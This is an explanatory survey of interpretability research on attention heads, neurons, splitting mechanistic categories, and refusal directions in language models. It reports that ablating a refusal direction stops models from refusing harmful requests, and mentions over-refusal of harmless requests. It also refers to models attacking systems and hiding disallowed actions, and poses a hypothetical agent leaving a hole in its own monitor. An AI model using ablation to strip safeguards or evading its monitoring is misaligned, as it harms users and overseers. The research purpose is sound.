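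Nam and colleagues still begin with "a dataset that defines a task", so a head's role is relative to that dataset. The objective also rewards the correct text, even when the model would have written something else, so the procedure counts a head that causes mistakes as interfering and shuts it off. The gates therefore show which heads help the model succeed. To explain the model's errors, a researcher would have to use the model's own answers as the target text.

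The heads' roles also changed between runs. Across four Llama 3 models and three kinds of task, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs. On syntax questions, at most 1.5% of a model's heads were facilitating in all ten, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. Even without templates, then, the method did not identify a unique set of heads.

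### Reading a head's operation from its weights

It is possible to do without prompts altogether. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiplied the matrix that determines what a head writes by the model's input and output vocabularies:

M = E × W_VO × U

The resulting matrix has a row and a column for every token. The entry in the "France" row and "Paris" column measures how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". To test for an operation such as naming capitals, Elhelo and Geva computed the share of matching pairs in which the second token's entry was among the highest in the first token's row.

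The scores predict behavior fairly well. In one test, removing the heads that scored highest on capitals cut a model's accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks barely changed. For known operations, the method also found heads that earlier studies had missed, perhaps because a study of one task only measures what a head does on that task's prompts.

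Here the researcher chooses the list of relations. Elhelo and Geva tested 20, and counted a head as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs passed. To find operations nobody had listed, they selected the tokens that each head amplifies most and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern, which produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in two models. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs selected this way had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.01 with the highest-scoring pairs in M, so the selection method strongly affects which pairs are described.

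M also covers only what a head writes, not where it attends. It could show that a Name Mover Head copies names, but not why it copies "Mary" rather than "John". Context can also change the operation a head performs. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation between the score and the head's actual output in Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

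### How much of a large model researchers can describe

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that much of this machinery is unnecessary because individual neurons are already understandable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing", though Cammarata doesn't think the exact number matters much.

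*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations on each run raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages where a neuron fired from random text.

The reception was mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts such results come from, since the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected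 behavior. An average increase of 2.9% could hide a large loss on a few unusual prompts.

Even a single neuron's description depends on whether a researcher looks at the prompts that activate it or at what it adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts alone would suggest two unrelated subjects, but a researcher who looked at what the neuron adds would see one function. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

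In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected by their descriptions and effects usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. But neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training. Naming the target first seems to work better for detecting a known problem, while starting from the model's parts helps when nobody knows what the problem is.

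Even with a complete account of a model, researchers would still need to define a target behavior before they could answer a safety question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's hope of calculating from a model's structure how often it would fail catastrophically, without first observing a failure. The calculation requires a description of the inputs the model will receive and a definition of the failure.

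### The turn toward nearer goals

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. The team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

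Part of the reason is urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what led them to do so. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas tools that translate activations into text already support monitors in use at Anthropic, although these tools are not reliable enough to be the main defense.

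Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the new approach as work grounded in proxy tasks that researchers can test empirically. Other researchers, including some at Goodfire, still pursue fuller decompositions.

The change makes the choice of target more important. A team decomposing a whole model can decide later what to explain, and can reuse the same parts for another behavior if its first description turns out to be poor, but a team building a monitor has to decide at the start which cases count as misaligned. If its proxy task leaves out the cases that matter, good results on that task are weak evidence about them.

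Investigating a single incident involves the same choice. Suppose an agent writes code that leaves a security hole in its own monitoring system. Comparing that run with runs in which the agent wrote sound code could reveal what leads to bad code, but not whether the agent was confused or meant to escape oversight. To tell these apart, investigators would also need runs in which the agent left a similar hole in code unrelated to monitoring.

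## Testing whether one label covers one mechanism or several

A word such as "memory" or "refusal" may cover one mechanism or several. When a category turns out to have two distinct mechanisms, scientists often split it. The standard example is H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat life-threatening epilepsy. Afterward he could still read, write, learn new skills and remember much of his childhood, but he couldn't retain new facts or events. Neuroscientists took this as strong evidence that memory for facts and events ("declarative" memory) is different from memory for skills ("procedural" memory).

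Interpretability researchers reason in the same way when they find two directions for refusal and infer that a model has two kinds of refusal.

### The splitting rule and its circularity

Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, breaks the argument about memory into steps:

1. Damage can disrupt declarative memory without procedural memory, and the reverse.
2. If damage can disrupt two phenomena independently, they have distinct mechanisms.
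3. If the instances of a supposed kind have two distinct mechanisms, there are really two kinds.
4. Declarative and procedural memory are therefore two kinds.

Craver accepts the conclusion about memory but thinks step 3 fails in other cases. Either kidney can fail without the other, yet nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. A split also requires the mechanisms to differ in what triggers them, what they contribute or how they developed. Craver applies the rule only to properties and activities, because a mouse contains many mechanisms and is still one kind of animal. Refusal is an activity, so the rule could apply to it.

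Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention plays some part in three decisions researchers must make to apply the rule: which mechanisms define the category, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. A mechanism's boundaries depend on the phenomenon it explains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) also notes. Researchers therefore have to decide what refusal is before they can count its mechanisms, even though the count was meant to settle what refusal is.

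Suppose a model has one detector for dangerous requests and another for requests with missing information, and both activate the same late component, which produces "I'm sorry". If the target behavior includes detecting a reason to refuse, the model has two mechanisms that share a last step. If the behavior starts only after a reason has been detected, there is one mechanism. More ablations won't show which description is right, because both fit the same circuit.

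*Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) shows how the circle arises in the laboratory. In the stop-signal task, people have to cancel an action when a signal appears. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. Psychologists use both to measure "response inhibition", but the Simon task may also involve choosing between responses. To find out whether the two tasks measure one capacity, researchers can compare the brain mechanisms behind them. No two mechanisms are identical cell for cell, so the researchers have to decide which differences matter, and that depends on the capacity they want to explain.

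Francken and colleagues don't consider the circle vicious, since each round can use new tasks. For example, there were two theories of how the brain uses predictions to interpret a noisy image. One was that the brain suppresses signals that match the prediction, and the other was that it sharpens them. A later experiment with different images and sounds favored sharpening, at least for now. Scientists studying temperature also began with the feeling of heat, long before they knew what that feeling detected.

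The philosopher Slater argues that theories of natural categories rely too heavily on mechanisms, and he instead bases the categories on how stably a group of properties occurs together. Refusal could then remain one category even if it had several mechanisms. This view may be enough for predicting refusals, but an engineer couldn't use it to determine whether one intervention will affect all of them.

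### Should brain data revise mental categories?

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about "cognitive ontology", the list of mental processes that their theories assume. Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* describes a brain region that is more active when people look at words than at checkerboards. One team concluded that its function was to identify written words. But the region is also active when people name pictures or read braille, so its activity is weak evidence that someone is reading.

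In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that the categories were at fault and proposed describing each region by a function general enough to cover every task that activates it, in this case "sensorimotor integration". Russell Poldrack and collaborators went further and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, suggested rebuilding the list of mental processes from the data. In *Discovering Relations Between Mind, Brain, and Mental Disorders Using Topic Mapping*, Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues (2012) searched a large database of imaging results for such a structure. The results confirmed many existing ideas about how the brain organizes cognition, which is some evidence that the old categories weren't all wrong. In 2014, Michael Anderson also proposed revising the categories from the bottom up, and emphasized that what a region does may depend on activity elsewhere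 in the brain.

Klein objects that a general enough label explains very little. A truck's pistons, for example, usually power it, but with an engine brake they slow it down. A description that covers both functions would be true of nearly everything under the hood. McCaffrey and Machery (2016) argue in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision* that Anderson's approach commits reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a real thing. Other critics doubt that mental processes and brain regions should match one to one, just as we don't expect to find a brain area for the tennis forehand.

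Researchers' assumptions also affect how they interpret the data. Two teams compared brain activity while people looked at faces and at houses. One had hypothesized a specialized process for faces and took the difference in activity as support for it. The other regarded recognizing faces and recognizing houses as versions of one process, and took the difference to show how that process works.

Klein prefers to test existing categories against whole patterns of activity. Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues did this by collecting imaging results for four supposed components of mental control and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier easily distinguished all four from bilingual language tasks, which served as a control. Most of the four were also fairly distinct from each other, but "task switching" was hard to tell from the rest. Klein takes this as some reason to drop task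 switching from the list. Even the distinct categories had overlapping patterns, so a shared component, such as an attention head that contributes to two behaviors, doesn't show that the two behaviors are one.

### Double dissociation

H.M.'s case is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Retaining facts might be harder than learning skills, in which case any serious damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second case with the opposite pattern, and they have found such a pair in vision. After carbon monoxide poisoning, the patient D.F. couldn't recognize objects by their shape but could put a letter through a mail slot without error. People with optic ataxia, which also results from brain damage, can often recognize an object but misreach for it. A difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns.

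In a language model, the equivalent test of behaviors A and B has four steps:

1. Measure both behaviors in the intact model.
2. Ablate the components that seem to matter for A, and measure both again.
3. Restore them, ablate the components that seem to matter for B, and measure both.
4. Repeat with random components of the same number and kind.

If ablating the components targeted for behavior A mainly damages A, ablating those targeted for behavior B mainly damages B, and random ablations do neither, then A and B depend on at least partly different components. A similar test found this pattern in the tiny transformers that copied words with attention heads and recalled them with MLP blocks.

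Two behaviors that can be disrupted independently may still share a mechanism. Craver cites David Plaut's argument that researchers can independently disrupt two categories of memory that share a single neural network. Damage to different parts of one mechanism may affect some of its uses more than others. Failing to find a dissociation is also inconclusive, because a large ablation can break both behaviors even when their mechanisms are separate, and backup components can hide the damage to either.

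The effect of damage also depends on its timing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change apparently disrupts other regions that were working normally. Ablation in a language model is also sudden, so it may exaggerate what a component does.

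### Four ways to test transfer

To test whether probes transfer, researchers train a probe on the activations for A, score it unchanged on B, then do the reverse. A high score means that some information separates positive from negative cases in much the same way in both sets, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, Hu and colleagues note that researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but that only some of this activity predicts how people categorize the object. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a probe can rank every positive case in B above every negative one and still label all of them positive at the cutoff that worked for A.

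Cross-steering tests whether a direction found using behavior A also changes behavior B. Researchers add the direction at several strengths while testing B and compare the results with those of random vectors of the same length. Success shows that the direction can affect B, but not that the model normally uses it to produce B. The direction might act on a late step that both behaviors share, even if their mechanisms otherwise differ, or push the activations into a state that never occurs on its own. In a toy model that tracked two hidden processes, Erramilli found that an intervention could improve control of the intended state while also changing the other. Researchers therefore need to measure behaviors they didn't mean to change.

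The angle between two directions is the easiest comparison to compute. Its cosine is

cos θ = (r_A · r_B) / (‖r_A‖ ‖r_B‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine between directions for unrelated behaviors is a better baseline than the cosine between random directions, because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even 0.2 looks large by comparison.

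A shared comparison group can also produce a high cosine. If the average activations for A, B and the comparison prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the comparison prompts to A and to B are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even though A is no closer to B than to the comparison prompts. Using separate comparison prompts for A and B avoids this.

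The last option is to run the circuit found for A on the prompts for B. A high score shows that the circuit is sufficient for both behaviors, but it may contain two mechanisms, like the circuit for sums and boxes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests other ways to compare circuits across models, including when their parts appear during training. In four sizes of Pythia model, heads that attend to the previous word appeared after about 1,000 training steps, though their positions varied more than their timing. Researchers could also compare when two behaviors appear in one model. If A appeared long before B, B would probably need something that A doesn't.

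### An invented case of one-way transfer

Suppose A consists of dangerous requests that a model refuses, and B of requests it declines because they lack information, such as "Summarize the attached report" with no report attached. Each set also includes requests that the model answers. Researchers train one probe on each set and get these AUROC scores:

| | Scored on A | Scored on B |
|---|---|---|
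| Probe A | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probe B | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The angle between the probes is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry. If the test sets are large enough to rule out chance, at least three explanations remain.

One explanation is that the model has a single signal for declining, but probe A learned a shortcut instead. The dangerous requests mention weapons and poisons and the answered ones don't, so probe A detects those words, which don't help on B. Probe B had no such shortcut and learned the common signal.

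Another possible explanation is that the model has two separate signals, but many of the dangerous requests are also vague. Probe B would then detect the missing information in those requests, even though the model refuses them because they are dangerous.

The model may also recognize the two problems separately but use the same last step for both. Probe A would then detect the recognition of danger, which is absent in B, while probe B would detect the decision to decline, which is present in both.

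Three further experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could retrain probe A with requests that the model answered but that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. They could score probe B on dangerous requests that include all the necessary information. They could remove probe B's direction while the model runs and count the refusals.

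| Explanation | Retrained probe A on B | Probe B on fully specified dangerous requests | Effect of removing probe B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, with a shortcut in A | Rises to about 0.9 | Stays near 0.90 | Fewer refusals in both sets |
| Two signals that often occur together | Stays near 0.60 | Falls toward 0.5 | Fewer refusals in B only |
| Separate recognition, common last step | Low in early layers, high in late ones | Stays near 0.90 | Fewer refusals in both sets |

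Real results would probably be less clear. If removing the direction changed nothing, probe B may have been detecting information that the model doesn't use. Retraining probe A could also replace one shortcut with another. If the third explanation held up, researchers would still have to decide whether to count one mechanism or two, which depends on whether the target behavior includes recognizing the problem.

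### False splits, false unity and matched controls

A false split occurs when two datasets differ in topic or wording and researchers mistake that difference for a difference in mechanism. Suppose refusal adds the same vector *b*, of length 1, to the activations on every topic. The difference between chemistry and poetry is a vector *t*, of length 2 and perpendicular to *b*. One team subtracts answered poetry requests from refused chemistry requests and gets *b* + *t*. Another subtracts answered chemistry requests from refused poetry requests and gets *b* − *t*. The cosine between their directions is

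(1 − 4) / (1 + 4) = −0.6

The two directions are mostly opposite, even though the model refuses in exactly the same way on both topics. If each team had compared refused and answered requests on a single topic, *t* would have canceled and both teams would have found *b*.

To build matched controls, researchers take each case that shows the behavior and find or write one that doesn't but is similar in topic, length, format and vocabulary. They have to avoid matching on anything that is part of the behavior. For example, if refusal is defined to include recognizing that a request is dangerous, they shouldn't match the cases on danger.

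Shared wording in the outputs can cause the opposite error, false unity. If the model begins both kinds of refusal with "I'm sorry", a probe trained on replies of one kind may transfer perfectly to the other by detecting the apology. Steering can mislead in the same way if success is measured by the probability of "sorry", because a direction that only makes the model apologize will seem to control both kinds of refusal. Useful controls include refusals without an apology and apologies without a refusal, such as "I'm sorry your flight was late. Here is how to claim a refund." A third, unrelated behavior is also useful, much as the bilingual tasks were in the brain study. If a probe for A works as well on that behavior as on B, its success on B is little evidence that A and B share a mechanism.

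### Does the measure capture the concept?

Even a probe that transfers well under matched controls may not measure what it is named after. Psychologists call this problem construct validity. A construct is something they can't observe directly, such as reasoning ability, and a test of it is valid if the scores reflect that ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what validity requires.

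- Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observations. A test is valid if its scores fit that network.
- Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane asked whether the evidence supports the way people interpret and use the scores.
- Denny Borsboom requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores.

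Interpretability seems well suited to Borsboom's account because its researchers look for internal causes. But Freiesleben considers the evidence too fragmentary for complex abilities, because most mechanisms researchers have found belong to narrow behaviors. The circularity in the splitting rule is also a problem here. Researchers can show that an internal signal raises a refusal score, but they need an independent account of what refusal is before they can call that signal "refusal".

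Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account and recommends writing down the network before designing any test. This helps prevent construct underrepresentation, in which a test omits part of the concept. For example, a refusal score based only on dangerous requests omits requests the model declines for lack of information, if those count as refusals. A network for refusal might predict that the score rises when the model withholds help politely, bluntly or in another language, and stays low when the model apologizes and then helps. If a prediction fails, either the measure or the researchers' idea of refusal needs to change, and the failed prediction alone doesn't show which.

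## Refusal

Arditi and colleagues found one refusal direction per model, while Joad and colleagues found several. Part of the disagreement was over what "refusal" means, since researchers have used the word for at least four different things they measured.

| What counts as refusal | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| The reply is likely to open with a refusing word | Score of words such as "I" or "Sorry" at the first token, compared with words such as "Sure" or with all other words |
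| The reply contains a set phrase | Search for "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and similar phrases |
| The reply contains no harmful content | Verdict of a second model that labels text safe or unsafe |
| The model recognizes that the request is harmful | Probe or direction that separates harmful from harmless requests |

The four measures agree when a model answers a dangerous request with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." They disagree on many other replies, such as these invented ones:

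| Request and reply | First word | Set phrase | No harmful content | Harm recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Probably not |
| A request for a threatening letter to a neighbor. "Here is a firm letter without the threats." | No refusal | No refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "Who won the 1931 Eastfield chess cup?" "I don't know." | Refusal, if "I" is on the list | No refusal | Refusal | No refusal |

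The third measure makes sense only for harmful requests, since a good cake recipe, like a refusal, contains no harmful content. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports another weakness, which is that the safety classifier Llama Guard often gives low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant text. The paper also finds that a reply without a refusal phrase often isn't a harmful answer. If an experiment makes a model produce gibberish, a check for refusal phrases can therefore show that the model no longer refuses, while Llama Guard still rates it as safe.

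### The single direction of 2024

Arditi and colleagues used three of these measures. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then compared the candidates with a quick first-token score:

refusal metric = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of a few tokens that typically begin a refusal. For the Gemma and Llama models, the only token used was "I". The chosen direction was then tested on full replies with two separate scores, a refusal score based on set phrases and a safety score from Llama Guard 2. In all 13 models, removing the direction lowered both scores on harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

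The result is strong evidence that one direction can control whether these models decline harmful requests. It is much weaker evidence about what the direction represents, partly because the team filtered the validation and test sets. They dropped harmful instructions that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, so harmfulness and refusal almost always coincided in the remaining prompts.

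In one example, Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga. The model's output was a refusal stating that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", which suggests that the direction represents more than a tendency to apologize. They acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger".

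### Recognizing harm and declining to help

To separate harm from refusal, a study needs the cases that the 2024 filter removed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They looked at activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's words.

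At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered was closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by response, so the same request was closer to the harmless requests that the model answered. Where researchers read the activations is therefore part of the task specification. *HARC* (2026) follows this method and computes both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position.

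Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal counts can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing call for opposite answers. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no.

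When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", but this is weak evidence because the model already gave that answer. A request to make a bomb provides stronger evidence, because the model normally answers "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". That answer means the request is harmless, so the refusal direction was apparently promoting a negative word regardless of the question.

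A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The research team replied that "refusal rate" in this test meant how often the model answered "No", and that the direction may work shallowly, by producing words of refusal. It remained an open question whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer.

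The test has had mixed results since. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), adding a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. However, it flipped none of Llama's replies in a stricter version with matched strengths and a random direction for comparison, so the causal evidence from this follow-up comes from Qwen.

Two other methods separate harm from refusal. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Yeo and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features for harmful content that feed into later features for refusal. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features far more than suppressing random ones. It also lowered the model's probability of opening with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

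Yeo and colleagues consider a first-token measure only a proxy for refusal, which takes many tokens to express. When they searched with that measure alone, they often found irrelevant features, so they limited the search to features similar to the refusal direction. They had computed that direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the search still depended on the older definition. It might have missed a feature for declining politely on other grounds.

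Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They measured harm recognition with probes, and refusal with this score at the start of the answer:

refusal evidence = ln(sum of e^logit over refusing words) − ln(sum of e^logit over complying words)

Probes could already detect harmfulness before assistant training, most easily in what early attention layers add to the residual stream, and training didn't systematically improve this. But the MLP blocks' contribution to the refusal score, measured as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, rose in all 18 models. After training, the last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the positive contributions, up from 23%. The measure may explain some of this concentration in late layers, because a score based on output words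 favors components near the output. However, the MLP blocks also became more specific to refusal words relative to 16 control vocabularies, with the ratio rising from 1.10 to 4.20.

In six models that reason before answering, harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push toward words of refusal came only at the start of the answer. A first-token score taken at the start of the reasoning would miss that push.

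The two teams describe over-refusal differently. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Weng and colleagues found higher harm-recognition scores for over-refused requests than for harmless requests that the model answered. Both findings can be true, because a model may represent a question about killing a frozen program as slightly more dangerous than a question about cake, but still much closer to the cake question than to a question about bombs.

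### Many directions that meet one definition

Researchers can also define a refusal direction by its effects and search for every direction that has them, instead of comparing two sets of prompts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) required that adding more of the direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

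Many directions qualified. In every model tested, the team found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0 and at least one above 0

where the b's are perpendicular directions. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When the team removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because each layer transforms whatever it receives. They therefore defined a stricter condition, "representational independence", in which removing either direction leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each further one had less effect. Intervening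 on several at once had a larger effect, which the team takes as evidence of separate mechanisms.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an intervention can work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. The search also used a single set of target replies, which the team generated with the older direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also chose harmful requests as the prompts, so the cones describe several ways to influence one kind of refusal. The cones don't show whether a model declines for different reasons in different ways.

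### What the decision depends on

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether a model's refusals depend on everything it represents about right and wrong, or only on a cue that something is harmful.

The main experiment ran 42 matched pairs of requests through OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers also release versions from earlier training stages. Reblitz-Richardson swapped the model's activity between the two requests in each pair, only along the top *k* directions associated with moral content. The table shows how much of a full swap's effect this partial swap reproduced, both on the model's moral judgment and on refusal.

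| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept changing OLMo's judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Swapping a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of swapping all 16 moral directions. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend mainly on a harm cue and on information outside the moral directions.

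With 42 pairs, however, the difference between the two effects is uncertain, and the 95% interval for one version of that difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39. The "refusal" score here also measures movement along a refusal direction. OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe harmful requests in one test, so the score may not reflect the model's behavior.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions had about as much effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgment (0.79), while swapping the harm direction alone had an effect of only 0.59. Llama apparently uses broad moral content when it refuses. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

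The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational, and it shows how a definition can produce a finding. At the end of the instruction, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977. But the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, so Reblitz-Richardson calls the conclusion that refusal reads harm "close to tautological" at that position. During the model's reasoning, where the directions are less entangled, the cosine similarity was 0.49.

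### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

All of these studies started from harmful requests. Models also decline when they don't know something, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases.

The data consists of 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in nearly the same words. One template is "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" If the target is an office that doesn't exist, the model should refuse because it doesn't know the answer. If the target is a private person, it should refuse on safety grounds. Each of these two prompts is matched with a control that the model should answer, such as the same question about a public library.

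Language models helped design the categories and wrote candidate sets of prompts, which automated checks reduced to 269. The team kept only the 213 sets on which all six models refused both prompts that called for refusal and answered both controls. This makes the comparison clean but excludes borderline requests, where the two kinds of refusal might behave differently.

The six models were the released versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a further-trained version of each. Son and colleagues trained these last three first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to decline unsafe ones. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt and computed a direction for each kind of refusal from the refused prompts and their controls. They also ran a transfer test with probes. The table gives results at the layer where the two directions were most similar.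 Every column except the first shows accuracy, with chance at 0.5.

| Model | Cosine between directions | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.794 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama, further trained | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen | 0.789 | 0.962 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
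| Qwen, further trained | 0.750 | 0.962 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma | 0.711 | 0.962 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma, further trained | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

The cosines correspond to angles of about 37 to 46 degrees, so the directions are similar but not identical. Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the direction halfway between the two. This figure follows directly from the cosine *c*, as √((1 + *c*)/2), so it isn't separate evidence. It would be 0.71 even for two perpendicular directions.

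One of their controls doesn't support the conclusion they draw from it. They reason that if shared templates explained the similarity between the two kinds of refused prompt, the controls should be at least as similar to each other. The controls were more similar in every model (0.938 against 0.898 in Llama, for example), as expected if shared templates were the explanation. Subtracting each kind's matched controls is a better safeguard against shared wording.

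A probe trained on safety refusals separated the knowledge prompts about as well as it separated the safety prompts, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals did only slightly better than chance on the safety prompts. This gap also appeared in two newer models, in models given the two kinds of training in reverse order, and on another set of matched prompts.

Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on a shared refusal signal, while knowledge refusals rely more on a signal specific to them. The difference could also arise because a probe can score well on the knowledge set just by detecting unfamiliar names, since the refused prompts mention things that don't exist and the controls mention things that do. That shortcut wouldn't help on the safety set, where the targets are real in both refused and control prompts. Researchers could test this with prompts that contain invented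 names but are easy to answer, such as a request for a story about an imaginary office.

### Commit first, specify later?

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later layers add the grounds. To find when the grounds appear, they took the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that the safety direction doesn't share, and measured how far each kind of refusal moved along it. The two kinds of refusal stayed close together for most of the network and separated sharply in the last layers. In the further-trained Llama, the shared direction at the final layer raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy".

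The late separation may partly reflect scale, because the team didn't adjust these measurements for the size of the activations, which generally grows from layer to layer. The probe asymmetry was already present in early layers, so some information about the kind of refusal is available well before the final layers.

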